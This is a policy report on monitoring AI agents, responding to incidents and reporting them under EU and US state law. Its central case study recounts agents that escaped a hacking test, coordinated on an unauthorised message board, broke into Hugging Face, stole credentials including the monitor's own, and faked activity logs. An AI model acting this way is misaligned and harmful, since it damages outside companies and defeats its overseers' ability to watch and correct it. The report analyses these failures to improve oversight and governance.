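Developers have reported declines too. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary more pessimistic than AISI, argues that within a year, monitoring of written reasoning will very probably be unable to do what OpenAI now relies on it for, and that OpenAI has no promising replacement, though the company is investing in other methods. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

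AISI's position fits the evidence better, because the monitors in its tests still caught many attempts. But developers cannot assume that a monitor that worked on their last model will work on the next, and alert counts will not show whether it does. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) points out that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Either change would reduce the number of alerts, so developers have to test the monitor on cases where they already know whether it should raise an alert.

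### Monitoring a developer's own agents

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Agents built on these models may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the tools that train the next model, and no customer or outside deployer can notice a problem. Tests before release can also miss some misbehaviour because it appears only in long sessions with real tools. OpenAI believes that monitoring internal coding agents should become standard across the industry, according to AINews.

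METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to watch its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

Training runs need monitoring because a model can already act during them, often with tools and without a person present, and because training can reinforce mistakes by rewarding them. One of the year's best-known failures, the compromise of Hugging Face, happened during internal tests, before OpenAI had released the models. A monitoring plan that covers only released products would leave out such tests.

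Internal monitoring also affects accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI less scrutable to make it more capable. Without a reliable record, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent misread an instruction, followed a bad one or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. These cases call for different corrections, and different people may be to blame.

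### Whether a monitored agent is under human oversight

A company can fairly argue that monitoring makes human oversight more substantive. A reviewer has time to examine each of 20 alerts a day, but not each of 1,000 commands awaiting approval. People also decide what the monitor looks for, set the alert threshold and can stop the agent. The technical primer describes monitoring as a way to trigger either automated safeguards or human review.

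The opposing view is that human review has become a formality. If the monitor misses a harmful run, nobody sees it. If it raises an alert, the reviewer may accept the alert without checking it, as reviewers often do with other automated advice. With the threshold at 60 in the example, about 200 of the 216 daily alerts are false, so a reviewer may instead learn to dismiss them quickly.

Sampling the unflagged runs would rarely find the harmful ones the monitor missed, just as sampling an agent's actions rarely catches a single harmful action. In the example, someone who reads 100 unflagged runs a day would find one or two harmful runs in a year, so the company needs to plant harmful test runs to estimate how many the monitor misses.

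Monitoring counts as human oversight of an agent only to the extent that people can change what happens. The person who receives an alert should see the original log as well as the monitor's summary, and be able to stop the run without asking for permission. If the monitor blocks actions by itself and a person reads a weekly report, the company has a useful automated safeguard under some human supervision, and its plan should describe it that way rather than claim that a person oversees each agent.

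### What a plan should record

Most risk management standards treat monitoring and recording as activities that run through the whole process, as Ziosi and colleagues note. A plan could make its claims about monitoring checkable with four entries like these, in which the figures are invented:

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of runs monitored, including training and internal tests, and whether the monitor sees reasoning | 90% of runs; actions and reasoning |
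| Detection rate | Share of planted harmful cases flagged at the threshold in actual use, with the rate of false alarms | 160 of 200 flagged; 0.2% false alarms |
| Response time | Time from alert to human decision, including the slowest cases | Half within 6 minutes; slowest tenth over 45 minutes |
| Authority to halt | Who may stop a run, who may withdraw a model, and what happens if nobody answers | Duty engineer; head of safety; run pauses after 5 minutes |

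The share of harmful runs that a monitor flags depends on both its coverage and its detection rate. If it covers 90% of runs and detects 80% of the harmful ones among them, it flags 72% of all harmful runs, assuming these are spread evenly. The figure could be much lower if the unmonitored 10% includes the riskiest work, so the plan should also list what is not monitored.

The company should repeat the planted cases whenever it changes the agent, the monitor or the threshold. It should report detection rates both with and without the monitor having access to the agent's written reasoning. If the rate falls from 80% to 30% when the monitor sees only actions, the company depends heavily on written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. It would then have a reason to restrict the agent's access before the next upgrade.

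An average response time can hide slow responses to the most important alerts. If copying the customer database takes ten minutes, a response after 45 minutes is too late to stop the theft. The system should therefore pause a run automatically when a serious alert goes unanswered, as it does after five minutes in the example.

The authority to halt must also apply when stopping would disrupt the company's work. OpenAI took an unreleased internal model offline for further testing even though staff liked it and its absence slowed their work, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. A manager whose project depends on such a model has a strong reason to keep it running, so the plan should let someone else decide whether to halt it.

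## How a developer detects, contains and corrects an incident

Halting a model is only part of responding to an incident. Someone also has to find out what the model did, limit the damage, fix the cause and decide when it is safe to start again. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted a procedure for this from cybersecurity. For the coding agent that copies customers' passwords, it could have these steps:

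1. In preparation, the company decides who may stop the agent, how to rank incidents by severity and what customers will use if the agent is unavailable.
2. In detection, a monitor or a customer notices that the agent is sending data to an unknown server.
3. In triage, the person on duty checks that the report is real and ranks it as severe, because the data includes passwords.
4. In containment, the team stops the agent and cancels its access keys.
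5. In correction, engineers remove the cause, for example by taking away access the agent never needed or by retraining the model.
6. In recovery, the company tests the corrected agent and restores the service.
7. In review, it works out why its safeguards missed the theft, and changes them.

### Preparing people and tools

A response plan should list the members of the response team and the decisions each may make. The team needs lawyers and communications staff as well as engineers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the whole process one owner, such as the round-the-clock security team that many large companies already have.

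A plan that lets only the chief executive shut down a model fails if the chief executive is asleep. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. The security team works out what is happening by 5 a.m., and its leader shuts the model down without further approval because the plan allows it. Toyota goes further by letting any worker on a production line trigger a stop.

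Some failures happen too fast for people to handle. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Financial markets and nuclear plants have automatic cut-offs for this reason, and a developer can set similar ones for failures it can define precisely. But a false alarm that shuts off a widely used model could do serious damage. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

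Rehearsals should test the team's tools as well as its people. When Hugging Face investigated the 2026 attack on its systems, it first tried commercial AI models, but their guardrails blocked the malicious code it submitted for analysis. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to try their tools on real attack material before an incident.

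More than 20 specialists from industry, government and research, consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. The same specialists left them out of the ten most important priorities, so they probably saw playbooks as an easy gain rather than an answer to the largest problems.

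### Detection and triage

Companies cannot rely on monitors alone to detect incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common in generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

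One reason is that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of services. These monitors can measure how quickly a server responds but not the quality of its response, so users were often the first to notice bad output. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and the gap may narrow as they mature.

Generative AI incidents also took about 72% longer to bring under control. Chen and colleagues found that many had to move between teams, and they attribute these transfers to the large share of incidents that people reported. A customer who complains about a strange answer cannot know whether the model, a filter or a database caused it. A developer could save time by having its report form automatically attach the conversation and the model version.

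During triage, staff separate real incidents from false alarms and from activity the company has approved, such as a break-in test. AI developers have to be careful with approved activity, because a test of a model's hacking ability can turn into a real attack.

### Corrections and what they cost

Containment limits the harm from an incident, and correction removes its cause. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model, the developer can close the user's account immediately but cannot retrieve a design the user has already shared. The developer can also correct the model so that nobody else obtains the design from it. Correction takes longer because engineers have to check that the change works and has not caused new faults.

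Engineers under pressure often only contain an incident at first. Faults in code caused 21.5% of the severe generative AI incidents at Microsoft, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. On-call engineers preferred quicker measures, such as returning to an earlier version. This is sensible in an emergency if somebody later repairs the original fault.

O'Brien and colleagues describe five classes of correction, which a developer can combine.

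| Correction | Examples | What it costs customers |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account, or serve only an approved list | Banned users lose the service, as does everyone missing from an approved list |
| Limit how often people use the model | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Work slows down, and an agent may stop a few minutes into each hour |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or shorten the text a model can take in | Products that need the feature fail, and longer prompts stop working |
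| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing | Customers in a forbidden field need a substitute, and some agents cannot finish their tasks |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from sale, cut the power or delete it | Every product built on the model fails unless it has a fallback |

Narrow corrections leave most customers unaffected, but they require preparation. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026 because it could not identify the foreign nationals whom the government had barred. A developer with an approved list of hospitals and power companies could keep serving them while cutting off other users. Continuing to serve them may still be unsafe if attackers can take over their accounts.

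Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive the longer it has been available. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. A model that has been available for a year may be part of thousands of products. O'Brien and colleagues want customers in critical services to arrange fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

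The developer also loses income and may lose customers to a rival that keeps a similar model on sale. If it has contracts guaranteeing 99.9% availability, every hour of shutdown may also cost it refunds, which adds to the pressure to restore a dangerous model too early. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing an exception for safety shutdowns into such contracts. They also want developers to set a very high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and to involve outside testers in the decision if possible.

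### Why nobody can recall released weights

These corrections work only while the developer controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model can remove the download page, but people who already have copies can keep running them offline and pass them on. A corrected version replaces the old one only for users who install it, and someone who wants the dangerous ability will not install it. A developer whose closed model is stolen has the same problem.

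Cloud companies can close part of this gap. Serving a large model to many people takes a lot of hardware. Most of that hardware is in large data centres, whose owners could refuse to host a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct line between law enforcement and these companies. Neither measure would stop a small group from running the model on its own machines.

An open-weight developer lacks central control over its model after release, so it has to do most of its risk reduction beforehand. This lack of control can also help defenders, as it did when Hugging Face needed a model that would analyse malicious code.

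### What organisations do after incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to classify how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents, as reported in news articles. They classified the responses in 6,893 of 9,705 entries from three public databases. One entry can include several responses, and the ranges below show how the databases differ.

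| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3% to 4.4% |

The first row combines two types of response. Investigation was the most common single type, considerably more common than restricting or withdrawing the system. Either companies seldom use the corrections that O'Brien and colleagues describe, or they use them without telling the press. News articles are more likely to cover a lawsuit than a quick adjustment to a filter, and a company that stays silent may never appear in the data.

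Popchanovska and colleagues did not test whether any response worked or whether companies did what they announced. Their figures show which responses become public, but a developer could not use them to choose between restricting a feature and withdrawing a model.

### How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, compromised Hugging Face while looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is a rare detailed record of a developer's response to an incident. It describes the early signs that staff saw and what they did about them.

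On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an unauthorised message board. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking test, and they found that its agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during an approved hacking test.

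The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident after finding that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement with tighter controls. The tests resumed on 7 July.

As a response to a compromised server, this was quick and fairly thorough, but it fixed the server and left the models unchanged. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or why communication between the agents mattered. The team that saw the board in May and the responders who found it on 27 June had this information, but it did not reach those leaders.

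The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to discover agents attacking its internal network. While investigating on 20 July, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its own systems, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the following day.

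| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message, 12 May | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 54 days |
| A team notices the messages, late May | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | About 40 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue, 27 June | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 8 days |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | About a day |
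| First command on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Almost 8 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |
| Public disclosure, 21 July | Full technical report, 26 August | 36 days |

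OpenAI acted within hours or days once it recognised an incident, but recognition took weeks. OpenAI contained the incident on 19 July, too late to protect Hugging Face, where the intrusion had lasted from 11 to 13 July. The best opportunities to prevent the intrusion were in late May, on 27 June and before the tests resumed on 7 July.

The delay of five and a half hours on 19 July also did harm. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

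Stopping the model everywhere took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the model family behind most of the attack, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version. A developer can contain a model quickly only if it knows everywhere the model is running.

### How far to trust OpenAI's account

While OpenAI was still investigating, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked it to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a press event, and the company promised a report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

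The early disclosure was incomplete, and a week later OpenAI added that its agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. Waiting until it had all the details would have avoided later additions, but it would have left other companies unaware of the danger for another month.

SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to be sceptical of the first disclosure because the story also advertised how capable OpenAI's models were. The August report is more credible about the response because OpenAI admits in it to embarrassing missed warnings. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour separately. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the working practices that affected how it handled the early signs.

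### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has connected the monitors that read its models' written reasoning to an alert system, which is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If both time limits are met, a severe case should continue for no more than about an hour after the monitor finds it.

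The new default probably matters more than the time limit. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody on call saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, similar activity would have to stop unless staff could show that the alert was false, and the responders on 27 June already knew the activity was real. This would help only if OpenAI ranked the alert as severe, and it was still developing its severity levels in August.

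OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its response plan. It will specify which teams must take part and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. A named person responsible for approving restarts might have prevented the tests from resuming on 7 July, but only if they had heard from the team that saw the message board in May.

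OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for. A better test would be to plant a kind of misbehaviour the monitoring team has not seen before and measure how long the company takes to stop it.

### Whether governments should be able to order a shutdown

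OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its agents. The Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill, proposed in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the government order a shutdown. The United States still has no federal statute for frontier models, so officials do not yet have this power.

Supporters of a shutdown power can point out that a company withdrawing a model on its own may lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault, whereas a government order could cover both models. They can also cite the advice of 27 June, which shows that staff who run a test may be too used to alarming behaviour to recognise an emergency.

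However, the government would often act too late. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after the intrusion had ended, and officials would have known even less. They could have intervened earlier only if OpenAI had told them about the signs in May and June, and a company that fears a shutdown order has a reason not to report such signs. A shutdown power limited to models on sale would also not have covered the model behind most of the attack, which was an internal prototype.

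Officials can also order a shutdown on weak evidence, and experts still dispute whether the jailbreak that prompted the Fable 5 order was serious. An abrupt withdrawal could disrupt hospitals or power companies that use the model, and the government may not know which of them have a fallback. A shutdown order would not stop copies of open-weight models on private machines. If the law required a switch that officials could operate remotely, attackers would try to gain control of it.

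Many of these objections are weaker if officials can order something narrower than a full shutdown. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it that spring after fixing several of the violations. The case concerned privacy rather than a catastrophe, but the order covered only one country and gave the company a way to resume the service.

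A US law could similarly let officials order a short pause immediately, subject to court review within days. This would be faster than the process in Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the government to first show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Such an order works only if the developer can stop its own model, so regulators should require regular shutdown drills whether or not Congress passes the bill.

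### Failures that are hard to reproduce

Cybersecurity teams usually look for an intruder or a software fault. Once they find a fault, they can often reproduce it, repair it and confirm that it no longer occurs. But a language model may give different answers to the same request, so an engineer may not be able to reproduce a failure that a customer reports.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. Engineers change the model and test it in 1,000 such conversations without a failure. If the change had done nothing, they would still have had a 37% chance of this result. They would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to reduce that chance to 5%. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, they would need about 300,000. Even at that lower rate, a service with 10 million such conversations a day would have about 100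 failures daily.

Developers can learn more about a failure by replaying it under different conditions. Suppose an agent in a security test attacks a real company, much as agents in one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests took sustained action against real people in 2026. Investigators might suspect that the agent mistook its target for part of the test. To test this, they could replay the run many times and tell the model in half of the replays that the target is real.

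If attacks were much rarer in those replays, describing the target more clearly would be a promising correction. If they were just as common, the mistake was probably not the main cause, and engineers would have to investigate other possible causes, such as what the model's training had rewarded.

If a corrected model never attacks in the replays, that may only be because it recognised that it was being tested. Database repairs don't have this problem, because a database behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

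### Harm spread across many users

Triage works badly when cases that each look minor add up to serious harm. If an update makes a chatbot slightly more likely to agree with people's false beliefs, each conversation may seem too minor to alert anyone, but the total harm across millions of users could exceed that of a break-in that occupies the whole response team. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across many users counts as one incident or many. There is also no standard severity scale.

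A developer can partly solve this by ranking incidents by their estimated total harm and grouping complaints by model version. If complaints double in the week after an update, the developer can restore the previous version while it investigates. The ordinary procedure then works well because the developer knows when the failure began and has an earlier version without it.

Near misses are another source of early evidence. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. OpenAI's team observed a near miss in late May, when agents had reached the internet but had not yet broken into another company. The leaders of the July response might have known about it if there had been a central record.

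The procedure is least suited to harm that builds up gradually. If some users become more isolated or deluded over months of conversation, there may be no alert to triage and no earlier version known to be safe. O'Brien and colleagues are unsure whether the corrections they propose would work against such harms. Developers may need to work more like public health researchers, by following groups of consenting users over time and comparing those who use different versions of the model.

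## Reporting incidents to authorities

A developer that has contained an incident may also have to report it to a public authority. The authority can then warn others at risk, look for the same failure at other companies and decide whether the rules need changing. The EU and California already require frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. However, their definitions of a reportable incident leave out a great deal, and probably none of them clearly covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

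### What counts as a reportable incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

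The word "indirectly" makes the definition of a reportable incident fairly broad. If a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose and a nurse administers it, harming the patient, the incident can count because the software contributed to the harm. But if the nurse notices the error in time, the incident is not reportable, even if the software is about to repeat the error elsewhere.

California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

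- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

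Only the deception category covers danger that has not yet caused harm. If someone stole a copy of a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until somebody was hurt, even though nobody could retrieve the copy.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define the term identically. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's act had its own thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

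### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The table compares the three sets of deadlines. Article 73 of the AI Act, which does not yet apply, covers high-risk systems. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers systemic-risk models.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |
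| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories, to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days; 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if death or serious physical injury is imminent |

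New York will require companies to report incidents sooner than California does. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a deadline of 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred.

For companies that have not signed the Code, Article 55 of the Act sets no number of days and says only "without undue delay".

The Code also requires follow-up reports. The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how the company is responding. The company must then update the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to.

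The deadlines in the Code and in SB 53 start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. The Code partly corrects for this by telling signatories to check police reports, the press, social media and research papers for incidents, and to tell users and other companies where to report them.

### The Hugging Face events under California's definition

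Arnold and Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face break-in meets the definition that the three states share. The table follows their analysis and adds evidence published since. It is an interpretation of the definition, and no court has ruled on it.

| Part of the definition | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, with death or injury | No | There were no injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | There were no injuries, and the damage was limited |
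| Loss of control, with death or injury | No | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception: the model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Probably | Agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and faked parts of their activity logs |
| Deception: it did so outside an evaluation meant to elicit this | Probably | OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception |
| Deception: the incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | The break-in was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage |

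The incident is reportable only if it meets all three conditions for deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's independent report provided evidence of faked logs in late August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This evidence makes the case for deception considerably stronger.

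Unlike Arnold and Llerena, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If every evaluation were exempt, a developer could avoid reporting any escape that began in a test.

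Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, so a gain alone cannot satisfy the condition. But about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company without being told to. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a possible route to catastrophe, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided to report.

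California officials decided that the hack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He said this before METR published its evidence about the logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company.

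State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but on 22 August 2026 the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Those changes might prevent a similar incident, but they would not by themselves make one reportable.

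### The same events under EU rules

Article 73 would not apply even if it were already in force, because an agent taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system. The Code fits this incident much better, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and gives cyberattacks as an example. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so if the attack counts as such a breach, an initial report was due by 25 July.

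The reporting deadline may even have fallen before the attack. OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July over its own compromised server. If that incident was already a serious breach involving its models, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers.

One reason to doubt that the Code required a report is that its glossary gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention breaches. A breach might then count only if it also caused one of the four harms the Act lists. Stolen credentials could conceivably amount to serious harm to property, and exposed personal data could violate duties that protect fundamental rights. In July, however, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether any customer or partner data had been taken.

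The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies once a model is on the market, but OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, though not testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to clarify this.

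The exemption may not cover the whole incident. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved, and Article 55 could apply to it if it was on the EU market at the time. Under the Code, signatories should track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development.

The California and EU definitions therefore have opposite gaps. California's can cover an unreleased model, and the state's report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But it covers damage without injury only when the damage is enormous. The EU's definition covers much smaller damage but may not apply to unreleased models.

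Senior Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three companies during tests, had each informed them before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, so it must have briefed the Commission very soon after linking the incident to its models. The officials expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally.

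### An incident with no obvious deadline

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months they made about 18,000 posts there and used the site to message one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web, the company has since filed an incident report with the Commission.

Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable damage, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters because Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

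Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for violations that include giving it incomplete information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. The Commission had not announced any enforcement steps.

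According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour during training, evaluation or use, and promised its own disclosure framework. A company's framework could set a deadline for disclosing cases like the wiki, where the behaviour is alarming but the damage is slight, though it would bind only that company.

### What California does with a report

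Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Large developers also use it to send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

The office must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Counsel Stack reproduces the statute that contains these rules.

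The public will learn about incidents mainly from an annual summary, which will anonymise and combine information about those the office has reviewed. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. It could be very short, because if the Hugging Face break-in was below the threshold, few other events of 2026 are likely to have been above it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

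A low number could mean that there were few incidents, that the definition excluded them or that companies failed to report them. The office could help readers tell these apart by also publishing how many reports it received and how many it judged to be below the threshold.

### What the forms ask

An incident report in California needs only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Other bodies ask for much more. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's approach with proposals from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

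| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Database ID, serial or batch number, software version | How people used it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets |
| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left to the final report | Detailed categories from the start, such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
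| Harm | Type and severity | Type and severity | Also how often it occurs, whether it can be remedied and whether people could opt out |
| People affected | Mainly users | Wider groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses | Affected individuals and organisations |

The right reporting form depends on how the authority will use the answers. A serial number helps the authority find other copies of a faulty product, but doesn't help it work out why an agent left its test environment. Detailed categories make it easier to compare hundreds of incidents, but a company that must choose one in the first week may have to guess at the cause. Sidhu and colleagues suggest asking for basic facts first and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

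OpenAI could have completed California's form truthfully without mentioning that one of its teams had seen agents on an unauthorised message board in May. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to be able to ask whether a developer saw similar incidents beforehand, how long it took to detect the breach and how quickly it told those affected. The Code partly meets this aim by requiring reports to include the chain of events and any safeguard failures.

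The law firm act legal notes that the Commission's incident-report template for systemic-risk models has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three types. An official with several reports about one incident would have to work out their order.

### Near misses and harm spread across many people

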